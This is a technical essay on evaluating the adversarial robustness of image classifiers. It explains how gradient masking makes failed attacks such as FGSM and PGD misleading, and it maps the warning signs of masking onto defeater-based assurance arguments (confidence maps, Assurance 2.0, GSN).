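# Gradient masking and known attacks as defeaters in assurance arguments for machine learning robustness

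## Background: failed attacks as evidence, and arguments by elimination

An assurance argument is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system, usually that the system is safe or secure. When the claim is that small deliberate changes to a machine learning model's input will not make the model err, much of the evidence consists of failed attacks. An attack may fail because the model withstands it. But most strong attacks search for harmful changes using the model's gradients, the derivatives that show how its output responds to its input, and an attack may also fail because the gradients don't help that search. Researchers call this gradient masking. A model with masked gradients can look robust in every published test and still be vulnerable to a new attack.

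Machine learning researchers have described the signs of gradient masking and built attacks that get around it. Safety engineers have developed a method for supporting a claim by listing the reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and eliminating them. The two bodies of work have developed largely separately, although the engineers' method seems well suited to this kind of evidence.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

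The example here is an image classifier that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It sorts small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes. The classifier receives each photograph as a list x of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each), and y is the photograph's true class.

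*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example for x as another input, x′, that is close to x and that the classifier gets wrong. "Close" means within the distortion bound, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense of Mądry and colleagues, they set ε to 0.031 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each of the image's 3,072 values could therefore move up or down by about 8 of its 256 levels, and the picture would still look the same to a human.

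Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no adversarial example exists within ε. An input that the classifier already gets wrong also lowers robust accuracy, since leaving the input unchanged is allowed. The definition covers every allowed change, including those that nobody has tried.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who raises every input with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with n even when ε stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 0.031, it is about 95 times the average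 weight size.

### One step or many

The same reasoning gave Goodfellow and colleagues an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the network as if it were linear in the neighbourhood of x and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input number. FGSM uses only the signs of these rates and changes every input number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the original demonstration on GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, an ε of 0.007 was enough to make the network classify a panda as a gibbon. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reprint the picture.

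For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the bound, so its failure on an image proves that the image has no adversarial example within that bound. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, where FGSM with ε at 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM's failure on a deep network does not prove that no adversarial example exists, because the loss curves between x and the edge of the allowed range, and one straight step can miss adversarial examples that lie off the line. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to produce the best possible attack.

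Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is normally smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The attack then computes a new gradient at the resulting point, so it can follow curvature in the loss that FGSM's single step ignores. (The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss; the attack increases the loss itself.) Evaluators usually run PGD several times, each from a random starting point within the allowed range.

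Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD is good at finding points with high loss. For each of a handful of images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points and compared the final losses. The runs ended at points far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, and their experiment could hardly have ruled these out. All 100,000 runs followed the same model's gradients, so a problem with those gradients that keeps one run from finding a higher loss may affect the others too.

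How much the attacker knows also matters. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, usually including its gradients. If the defense uses randomness, Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not their outcome. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or builds adversarial examples on another model and hopes they carry over. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so should do at least as well. The classifier of Mądry and colleagues fit this pattern, with 64% accuracy against black-box attacks and 46% against white-box PGD.

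### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 test images and finds adversarial examples for 40 of them. Anyone can verify these examples by running the classifier on them, so robust accuracy on the 100 images is at most 60%. For the other 60 images, the evaluator knows only that this search, with its particular starting points and number of steps, found no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy is 35% if the search missed adversarial examples for 25 of those images, and zero if it missed them for all 60.

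More generally, let B(a) be the set of inputs that an attack a breaks, out of N. Then for every attack a,

robust accuracy ≤ 1 − |B(a)| / N

and several attacks together give a bound at least as tight as the best of them, because an input counts as broken if any attack breaks it. Let a second attack break 30 of the 100 images, 10 of which had survived the first. Taken alone it is the weaker attack, and yet the two together bring the bound down to 50%. Athalye and colleagues accordingly advise evaluators to score each image by whichever attack does best against it. What no number of attacks can supply is a bound from below. For that one needs a proof that covers every allowed change at once, and some defenses do come with one, but most do not.

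The upper bound that an attack gives can be far above a model's true robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues tested a model that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. The defense's designers had reported 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031 under their own iterative attack, and Athalye and colleagues got the same result when they reran it. When they attacked the same model at the same ε with a method built for this defense, accuracy fell to 30%. The reported 80% was a correct upper bound on robust accuracy, but it had been read as an estimate.

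The result for Mądry and colleagues' own classifier held up much better: Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and could not bring it below the original claim. Even so, this number is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues write of a guarantee, and their mathematics does contain one, since a model whose loss stays small under the worst allowed change is safe from every allowed attack. But nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly, and the loss PGD finds may be lower. Mądry and colleagues say that one can never be certain an attack has found the most adversarial example.

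Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defense fails, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Gradient masking

A search for adversarial examples can fail for simple reasons, such as too few steps or a bug in the code. Gradient masking can defeat even a correctly written attack, however long it runs. A model masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. Some models learn during training to have gradients that point the wrong way. In other cases, the design of the defense makes masking inevitable. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for these cases and distinguished three forms.

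- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defense contains a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding, or one that is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that randomise the network or its input, so that a gradient computed from one random draw misjudges the direction that works across all of them.
- **Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defense feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over, until the derivative shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of all proportion.

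Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses that the machine learning conference ICLR accepted in 2018 and that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. Using attacks designed for each type of obfuscation, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also described five patterns in attack results that often indicate gradient masking. Given these findings, an evaluator who reads that PGD failed against a new defense has good reason to ask why.

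### Claims, evidence and the rule between them

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe assurance as developing claims about a system, collecting evidence, and using both in an argument that justifies or rejects its deployment. They warn that an assurance argument can only set out reasons that engineers have already built into a system. Learned models lack the structure and design that could provide such reasons, so making the case after the fact may be infeasible. Arguments about learned models therefore rely heavily on tests.

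Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, a report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, compare the parts of such an argument to those of a legal case. There is a claim, such as "the defendant is guilty" or "the system is safe". There is evidence, such as fingerprints or test results. And there is an inference rule, the general statement that entitles one to move from this evidence to that claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, on whom they draw, called the rule a warrant and observed that people mostly leave it unsaid. Goodenough and colleagues write the whole step as

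if E, then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

where E is the evidence, C the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions. They make a point of the dots at the end, because nobody ever knows the full set of exceptions.

For the image classifier, E is the observation that PGD left 46% of test images correctly classified, and C is the claim that robust accuracy is 46%. The unstated rule is roughly "if PGD finds no adversarial example for an image, none exists". Few people would accept this rule without conditions, and the method of elimination is meant to collect those conditions.

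### From Bacon to defeaters

The idea of arguing by elimination goes back to Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* of 1620. Bacon rejected induction that only accumulates favourable cases, since one contrary case can overturn it, and wanted a method that reaches its conclusion by excluding alternatives. Donaldson (2013), in the James Lind Library's *Francis Bacon's comments on the power of negative observations*, translates the passage in which Bacon complains that affirmative instances move the mind more than negative ones, although negative instances carry more weight in establishing whether a general statement is true. Bacon illustrates this with the story of Diagoras, an atheist whose companions showed him a temple wall hung with tablets of people who had made vows to the gods and survived shipwreck. Diagoras asked where he might see the people who had made vows and drowned. A table of attacks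 that a model has survived may similarly omit attacks that would defeat it.

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned Bacon's idea into a scale. According to Isaac Levi's memoir *Laurence Jonathan Cohen* (2008), Cohen's 1970 book measured the support for a hypothesis by the severity of the tests it had passed. The investigator lists the circumstances that might make a difference, in order of importance, and tests the hypothesis while varying the first, then the first two, and so on. Each test passed raises the support by one grade. In a 1977 book, Cohen contrasted this "Baconian" probability with the ordinary "Pascalian" kind. An ordinary probability of zero for a statement means that its negation is certain, whereas a Baconian zero means only that nobody has yet established anything in the statement's favour, and its negation may also have a probability of zero.

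Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), engineers at Carnegie Mellon, adopted the idea in *Eliminative Induction*, arguing that a claim is justified only to the extent that the reasons for doubting it have been eliminated. They kept Cohen's method of counting, which records the doubt that remains, but dropped his ranking by importance, so each doubt counts the same. They also added a way to look for doubts, using the concept of a defeater from the philosopher John Pollock, who had distinguished reasons to reject a conclusion from reasons to distrust the inference behind it. In their 2012 report, they credit the logician Henry Prakken with a third kind, reasons to doubt the premises.

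Their example is the argument "Tweety can fly, because Tweety is a bird", which rests on the rule that if X is a bird, X can fly. The objection that Tweety is a penguin is a **rebutting** defeater. It attacks the claim itself, because penguins do not fly. The objection that Tweety is a bat is an **undermining** defeater, because it attacks the evidence that Tweety is a bird. (Bats fly, so the claim happens to be true, but the argument no longer supports it.) The objection that Tweety is still a juvenile, though of a species that flies, is an **undercutting** defeater. Tweety is a bird, but in this situation the rule does not justify concluding that Tweety can fly.

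Rebutting and undercutting defeaters are easy to confuse because both leave the conclusion in doubt. In the 2012 report, a rebutting defeater, if true, makes the claim false, while an undercutting defeater removes only the grounds for believing the claim, which could still be true or false. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives the standard example of undercutting for software tests, which is that passing the tests implies that the system works unless the tests missed important conditions.

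Goodenough and colleagues wrote in 2013 that a successful test result is meaningless by itself and gains its meaning from the particular doubt it removes. Their 2012 report illustrates this with a program made of four blocks of code and the claim that no block contains an error that every run through that block would expose. A successful test that runs through three of the blocks removes the doubts about those three but not the doubt about the fourth. A second successful test along the same path would remove no further doubts.

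Their longer example, about the keypad of a medical device, comes closer to a failed attack, because somebody looked for a flaw and did not find one. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and the evidence is that a design review found no ambiguities. They give two reasons this finding might be worthless. The reviewers may have examined an older design, which would undermine the evidence. Or the review may have been deficient, in which case the report "no ambiguities found" is accurate but gives no reason to think that there are none. Repeating the review in the same way would not remove this second doubt. They remove it with evidence that the review followed accepted practice for such reviews.

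An argument built entirely this way is called an eliminative argument. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain that such an argument tries to refute the claim that the system is unsafe, by refuting every reason it could be unsafe, rather than confirm that it is safe. Their own method prefers a positive argument and uses defeaters mainly to challenge it, as a guard against confirmation bias. They illustrate elimination with a newly installed electric light. If the light is faulty, the fault must be in the bulb, the switch or the wiring, so ruling out all three shows that the light works. When they return to the example, they find that this list is incomplete, because a bulb that works today may soon burn out.

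An attack on a neural network may fail to find an adversarial example for more reasons than applied to the keypad, and nobody can read those reasons off a wiring diagram. Some, such as masked gradients, are well known. Someone writing an assurance argument from a PGD result is therefore in much the same position as the keypad's reviewers. They have an accurate report that a search found nothing, and they still have to establish what that shows.

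## Stating the robustness claim and attaching each warning sign to it

Suppose an evaluator runs PGD against an image classifier on 1,000 test images, with ε set to 8/255, which rounds to the 0.031 of the earlier examples. The classifier still labels 550 of the images correctly. Its developers want to build an assurance argument on this result, and they leave themselves a margin of five percentage points:

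- **Claim:** At least 50% of test inputs have no adversarial example within ε = 8/255.
- **Evidence:** PGD left 55% of test inputs correctly classified.
- **Inference rule:** If this attack finds nothing, nothing is there.

The developers have to state the claim precisely before anyone can look for reasons to doubt it. It should name the version of the classifier, the test set and the measure of distance. Here ε limits the change to each pixel value separately. Athalye and colleagues point out that training a model only against such changes gives it limited robustness to changes measured in other ways, so the claim does not cover, say, a large change to a few pixels. The claim also covers every wrong label. If PGD had searched only for changes that make the classifier call a cat a truck, its failure would be weaker evidence, because "dog" would also have been an error.

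The weak point is the inference rule. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) lists "arguing from ignorance" among the fallacies that can defeat assurance arguments. Its example is the inference that a drone's battery must be healthy because it has never had a fault. Inferring robustness from PGD's failure to find adversarial examples has the same form, unless there is a separate reason to think PGD would have found them if they existed.

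Strictly, the developers could use a weaker rule. They need 500 robust images and have 550 candidates, so PGD may have missed adversarial examples for 50 of them, or one in eleven, without making the claim false. That margin allows for occasional misses but not for gradient masking, which can hide adversarial examples for nearly every image at once. Of the seven defenses in which Athalye and colleagues found obfuscated gradients, four fell to 0% accuracy under attack and two others to 5% and 9%, leaving aside any adversarial training combined with them.

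### What the attack measured and what the developers infer

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, uses evidence in two steps. The "evidence incorporation" step supports a claim about something measured, which describes what the evidence is. The "substitution" step then replaces this with a claim about something useful, which describes what the evidence means. In software testing, for example, the measured claim might be that the tests achieved a certain code coverage, and the useful claim that the program contains no unreachable code.

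*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows how the two can differ with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the counts left out planes that failed to return, so they showed where a plane could take damage and survive. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where the returning planes had no holes.

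For the classifier, the measured claim is that PGD, run with stated settings on a stated version of the model, found no adversarial example for 550 of 1,000 images. The useful claim is that those 550 images have no adversarial examples. Gradient masking is one way the measured claim can be correct while the useful claim is false.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest testing the step from one claim to the other with a confirmation measure. One of these comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. For a single image, let C be the claim that it has no adversarial example within ε, and let E be the observation that PGD found none. The weight of the evidence is then

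log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

The numerator is 1, because PGD can't find an adversarial example if none exists. The denominator is the chance that PGD finds nothing even though one does exist. Suppose PGD misses 5% of vulnerable images when it has useful gradients, and all of them when the gradients are masked. If an evaluator puts the chance of masking at 50%, the denominator is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and PGD's failure is only about twice as likely for a robust image as for a vulnerable one. If the evaluator puts the chance at 1%, the denominator drops to about 0.06 and the ratio rises to about 17. The value of the PGD result therefore depends largely on how confidently the evaluator can exclude masking.

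Bloomfield and Rushby mainly want assessors to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false, and they do not insist on a numerical answer. They also advise looking for further evidence that would be unlikely, given the first result, if the claim were false. Another run of PGD is weak evidence by this standard, because if misleading gradients made the first attack fail, they will probably make the second fail too.

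Their 2024 paper deals mainly with conventional computer-based systems, such as flight controls, and leaves machine learning to other work. But the distinction between measured and useful claims carries over easily to machine learning, because it concerns the evidence and doesn't depend on how the system was built.

### Which part of the argument each warning sign attacks

The table below combines two sources by applying Goodenough and colleagues' definitions of defeaters to the five behaviours and three design features that Athalye and colleagues describe. Rebutting defeaters attack a claim, undermining defeaters attack the evidence, and undercutting defeaters attack the inference rule.

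| Warning sign | What it attacks | Counterexample within ε? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack breaks more images than PGD | The inference rule, and the robustness of each newly broken image | Yes | PGD breaks more images than the one-step attack |
| Black-box attacks break more images than white-box attacks | The inference rule, and the robustness of each newly broken image | Yes | White-box attacks do at least as well |
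| An attack with no distortion bound breaks fewer than 100% of images | The inference rule | No | The attack breaks every image once the bound is gone |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed | The inference rule, and the robustness of each newly broken image | Yes | A large random sample finds none for the 550 images |
| A larger ε does not raise the success rate | The inference rule | Only if a run at a smaller ε broke images that the run at 8/255 missed | Success rises clearly as ε grows |
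| The model contains a non-differentiable step | The inference rule | No | An attack that substitutes a usable derivative breaks no further images |
| The model makes random choices when classifying | The inference rule | No | An attack that averages over many random draws breaks no further images |
| The model runs a long iterated computation | The inference rule | No | An attack that avoids differentiating through the iterations breaks no further images |

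For each row, the last column gives a result that would remove the doubt in that row and no other. If the developers get the opposite result, they have to repair the attack, rerun it and argue from the new figure. Whether the eight rows cover every way PGD can fail is a separate question.

The "yes" entries for one-step and black-box attacks can be explained by counting errors. Under PGD, the model misclassified 450 images. If it misclassifies 480 under a black-box attack with the same bound, at least 30 of those are images that PGD failed to break, and robust accuracy is at most 52%. The 50% claim could still be true, but the developers can no longer rely on the rule they used to infer it.

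The entry for a larger ε depends on which part of the success-rate curve is abnormal. An adversarial example within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so if the attack breaks an image at the smaller bound and misses it at the larger one, the evaluator has a counterexample to that image's robustness. If the only anomaly is that the success rate stays flat above 8/255, the evaluator has learned something about the attack but has no new adversarial example within ε.

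### Cases that are harder to classify

An adversarial example built on another model might fool this classifier on one of the 550 images that PGD failed to break, while staying within 8/255 of that image. This would rebut the claim that the image is robust, but not the 50% claim, which requires 500 robust images and would still have 549 candidates. Attacks would have to break 51 of the 550 images to show that the 50% claim is false.

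The example casts more doubt on the inference rule. PGD had the model's gradients and still missed an adversarial example, and it may have done the same on the other 549 images. An occasional miss should raise less doubt, because PGD can miss an image on an ordinary model if it uses too few starting points, and a longer search may then find the example. The doubt should be greater when black-box attacks break more images overall than PGD does, because bad luck is then a much less likely explanation.

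When an attack has no distortion bound, every image has an adversarial example, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck. If PGD still leaves 20% of images correctly classified, it has missed adversarial examples for those images, and this undercuts the rule. But the classifier could still be as robust as its developers claim, because the failed attempts produced no adversarial examples and the successful ones may have changed the image by far more than 8/255.

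Suppose the attack code contains a sign error, so that each step lowers the loss instead of raising it. The log still shows 550 correctly classified images, but the attack that produced it was not PGD. This bug fits Goodenough's description of an undermining defeater, which is a reason why an assertion about the evidence would be wrong. An attack run on an old version of the classifier also fits. Goodenough and colleagues similarly treat a review of an outdated keypad design as undermining. Masked gradients are different because the report of what PGD did remains accurate.

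Whether a doubt undermines the evidence or undercuts the inference depends partly on how the developers word the measured claim. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. If the developers write "PGD run to convergence" but the attack stopped too early, they have misdescribed the evidence, and the early stop undermines it. If they write "PGD with ten steps", the description is right, but the small number of steps undercuts the inference. Including the attack settings in the measured claim makes such doubts easier to classify. The symptoms alone may not identify the cause, since either masked gradients or a sign error can make an unbounded attack fail. An evaluator should therefore check the code before concluding that the inference rule is at fault.

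The three design features call for a different kind of caution, because an evaluator can spot them without running an attack. A random component is a reason to expect PGD to work poorly, but it does not show that it does, since the evaluator may already have averaged the gradient over many random draws. The randomness also matters only if it is present when the classifier is in use. Random cropping of the training images, for instance, need not leave any randomness in the finished model.

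Non-differentiable steps need similar care. Many neural networks use the ReLU, which has no derivative at zero, yet gradient attacks routinely succeed against them.

The defeater should state a doubt that an experiment can settle, such as "Unless the model's random component misleads PGD." If it instead reads "Unless the model contains a random component," it will hold for as long as the component stays in the model, whatever the results of the attacks.

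### The argument as a confidence map

Engineers can record these doubts in several notations. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and concludes that records of defeaters are often inconsistent and fragmented across notations. It proposes 16 criteria for what a record should contain, including the system version, the conditions under which the defeater applies and the component it affects. All three matter here, because a doubt that an evaluator has removed for one version of a classifier at one ε may return when the developers retrain the model.

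Goodenough and colleagues use a diagram they call a confidence map. It gives the inference rule a box of its own, and each defeater points to the part it attacks. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless", and undermining defeaters with "But". Set out as a list, the argument about the classifier looks like this:

- **Claim:** At least 50% of test inputs have no adversarial example within ε.
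  - **Rebutting:** Unless attacks show that more than 50% have one.
    - **Evidence:** PGD left 55% of test inputs correctly classified.
      - **Undermining:** But the attack code contained an error.
      - **Undermining:** But the attack ran on an earlier version of the model.
    - **Inference rule:** If PGD finds no adversarial example for an image, none exists.
      - **Undercutting:** Unless black-box attacks break more images than PGD.
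      - **Undercutting:** Unless PGD fails on some images even with no distortion bound.
      - **Undercutting:** Unless the model's random component misleads PGD.

The other rows of the table would also become undercutting defeaters at the bottom. Goodenough and colleagues treat these specific doubts as replacements for the more general rebutting defeater above them, so removing all of them removes it too. They also found it helpful to list the defeaters before considering how to remove them. For a PGD result, this would discourage developers from listing only the doubts that their existing experiments resolve.

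Other methods use these terms differently. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method of that name, applies "undercutting" to any evidence that is inadequate for its claim. Its examples include evidence from tests of an earlier version of the system, a problem that Goodenough and colleagues would call undermining. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also has only two kinds of defeater, rebutting and undercutting. Stating what a defeater attacks is therefore safer than relying on its label.

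### True, false and unsupported

Bloomfield and colleagues divide the defeaters of Assurance 2.0 into exploratory and exact ones. An exploratory defeater is a comment recording a doubt about any part of the argument, and can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". An exact defeater is a step within the argument. It is the negation of the claim it points to, and that claim must have no other support.

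Each claim, including the claim made by a defeater, is true, false or unsupported. The main rules are these:

- A measured claim is true if the evidence is present, and otherwise unsupported.
- A useful claim depends on the confirmation measure, provided that the measured claim and any side-claim (a condition attached to the step) are true. A strongly positive measure makes the useful claim true, a neutral one leaves it unsupported and a strongly negative one makes it false.
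- In other steps, the parent claim is true if all its subclaims and any side-claim are true, and otherwise unsupported.
- An exploratory defeater has no effect if it is false. If it is true or unsupported, the claim it affects becomes unsupported.
- An exact defeater gives the claim it points to the opposite value, or leaves it unsupported if the defeater itself is unsupported.

Suppose a reviewer notices a random component and attaches the defeater "this component misleads PGD" to the substitution step. Nobody has investigated the defeater, so it is unsupported. This makes the useful claim about the 550 images unsupported, along with the 50% claim that rests on it. If an experiment then shows that the component does mislead PGD, the defeater becomes true and both claims stay unsupported, because only refuting the defeater would restore them.

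Under these rules, an unexamined doubt has the same effect on the main claim as a confirmed one. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and advise checking the value of the defeater itself. If it is unsupported, someone has to investigate it, and if it is true, the developers have to change the argument and perhaps the classifier.

An exploratory defeater never makes a claim false. This suits gradient masking, which removes a reason to believe that a model is robust without showing that it isn't. A black-box adversarial example within ε, however, is counter-evidence that makes the claim of robustness for that image false. The parent claim then becomes unsupported rather than false, because, as Bloomfield and colleagues explain, concluding that a claim is false because a premise is false is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. "Unsupported" is the right status for the 50% claim,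 which may be true even if one of the 550 images is vulnerable.

In an eliminative argument, the natural target for an exact defeater is the side-claim of the substitution step, that PGD is a reliable search on this classifier. The defeater is that PGD is not reliable, and each row of the table offers a possible reason. One reason would be enough, so the step that lists them is disjunctive, meaning that the parent is true if any of the subclaims is true. The warning signs are little use for refuting an exact defeater of the main claim, such as "more than 50% of test inputs have an adversarial example within ε", because ruling them out removes reasons to distrust PGD but does not directly show that any image is robust.

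Under the published rules, if none of the subclaims in a disjunctive step is true, the parent claim becomes unsupported, not false. Refuting all eight reasons would therefore still leave the side-claim unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the parent may be judged false where the subclaims are equivalent to it, although their software does not make that inference. Here, equivalence would mean that PGD can be unreliable only for one of the eight reasons, which is a strong assumption.

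### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is widely used to draw assurance arguments, with claims as "goals" and evidence as "solutions". The Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains the GSN standard. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) adds a "dialectic extension" for recording challenges, in which a dashed arrow runs from a challenge to its target and a cross marks a defeated target.

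GSN is convenient for gradient masking because a challenge can target the arrow that links evidence to a claim. A failed attack with no distortion bound would challenge the arrow from the PGD result to the useful claim, not the result itself. SCSC warns that people easily challenge valid evidence when they should challenge the inference drawn from it. Crossing out an accurate PGD log because the gradients are masked would be that mistake.

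GSN's dialectic guidance also uses the words "rebut" and "undercut", but for the form of a challenge. A supported counter-argument rebuts a claim or any other target, while a piece of counter-evidence undercuts it. A black-box adversarial example therefore undercuts the claim that the image is robust, whereas Goodenough and colleagues would say that it rebuts the claim. SCSC acknowledges in a footnote that the terms mean something different elsewhere in the standard, and promises to resolve this in the next version.

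| Finding | Confidence map | Assurance 2.0 | GSN dialectic extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack breaks an image within ε that PGD missed | Rebuts that image's robustness and undercuts the rule | That image's claim is false; an exploratory defeater leaves the useful claim unsupported | Counter-evidence challenges the image's goal and the arrow from the PGD result |
| An attack with no distortion bound fails on some images | Undercuts the rule | An exploratory defeater leaves the useful claim unsupported | Counter-evidence challenges the arrow |
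| The attack code has a bug | Undermines the evidence | An exploratory defeater leaves the measured claim unsupported | A challenge to the solution that holds the PGD result |
| Nobody has examined the random component | An undercutting defeater that remains | A doubt that leaves the useful claim unsupported | An undeveloped challenge to the arrow |

The notations differ most in how defeat spreads. Assurance 2.0 has a fixed rule, under which one unexamined random component leaves the 50% claim unsupported. GSN has no "unsupported" value, and SCSC leaves the spread of defeat to expert judgement. In one of SCSC's examples, a claim loses one of its three supporting goals and still stands, with weaker support. The claim about the classifier is supported only by the PGD result, so if an expert crosses out the arrow between them, no other evidence supports the claim.

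## Running the five symptom tests and reading the results

Before rejecting the inference from the PGD result to the robustness claim, an expert would want results from the five tests that Athalye and colleagues describe. Each test compares attack results where one should always be better than the other. An attack that found every adversarial example would satisfy all five orderings, so if PGD violates one, it has missed some adversarial examples and the evaluator has to find out why.

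The orderings hold only between runs that differ in one respect. Before starting, the evaluator should therefore fix the 1,000 images, classifier version, distance measure, ε and loss, and record the number of steps, step size, restarts and query budget of every attack. Some apparent gradient masking is caused by a poor choice of one of these settings.

### One step against many

Because PGD can change direction after each step, it should make the model misclassify at least as many images as FGSM does at the same ε. If FGSM leaves 520 of the 1,000 images correctly classified and PGD leaves 550, the doubt about PGD remains. Athalye and colleagues think the likely cause is that PGD got stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, although the loss is higher elsewhere in the allowed range.

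The evaluator should first check that PGD could have reached the edge of the allowed range, as FGSM does in one step. If ε is 8/255, seven steps of 1/255 fall short because they move a pixel value by at most 7/255. From a random starting point, a value may have to cross the whole range, a distance of 16/255, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε. Doubling the number of steps should also leave the result unchanged.

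Some published evaluations run attacks for too few steps. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) mentions two defenses whose designers tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. The second defense is an ensemble of networks, and its accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when Pintor and colleagues attacked it with 100 steps. Its gradients were usable all along, so a diagnosis of gradient masking would have been incorrect, but the 48% still overstated its robustness.

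They also found a bug that can make PGD perform worse than FGSM. In the four most widely used attack libraries, PGD returned the last point of its run, even if that point did not fool the model and an earlier one did. FGSM computes only one point, so it cannot discard a successful one this way.

FGSM can also be the attack that fails. Gomes (2022) ran several attacks on 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. One classifier, trained on FGSM examples at 16/255, correctly classified 71% of the original test images but 77% of the images that FGSM had altered at 8/255. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. The iterative attack was still stronger than the single-step one, as expected, but the misleading gradients would defeat an argument that rested on FGSM, though not one that rested on PGD.

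Gomes proposes a large gap between accuracy under one-step attacks and accuracy under stronger attacks as a further warning sign. This sign needs careful interpretation because an ordinary undefended network in the same experiment also showed a large gap, with 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

### Black-box against white-box

PGD is expected to succeed at least as often as a black-box attack, but this isn't guaranteed, because PGD is only one of the attacks available to a white-box attacker, who can also run any black-box attack. The comparison is still informative because black-box attacks don't use the model's gradients, so masking does little to hinder them.

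Thermometer encoding shows this sign. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67% under adversarial examples built on another model. The white-box attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the images. Athalye and colleagues point out that this evidence of masked gradients was already in the designers' own evaluation.

Both attacks have to search the same range. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, compared PGD with the boundary attack, a black-box method, on images of handwritten digits. In some of these runs, they limited PGD to a change of 0.3 in each pixel, but limited the boundary attack to a total (Euclidean) distance of 1 or 2 from the original image. Neither range contains the other. Changing a single pixel by 1 stays within a total distance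 of 1 but exceeds the per-pixel limit of 0.3, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a total distance of 8.4. The boundary attack succeeded on 81% to 95% of images at distance 1 against three models on which PGD had stalled. This suggests gradient masking, but it isn't a matched test because the attacks searched different ranges.

The query budget matters most when the black-box attack does worse than the white-box attack. Gomes used SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points, with 256 samples and 15 iterations. On one undefended network, SPSA left 12% of images correctly classified while PGD left none, so this budget was too small to find all the adversarial examples. An evaluator should raise the budget until the black-box attack stops improving. If it still fails on every image that PGD failed on, that is some evidence against gradient masking.

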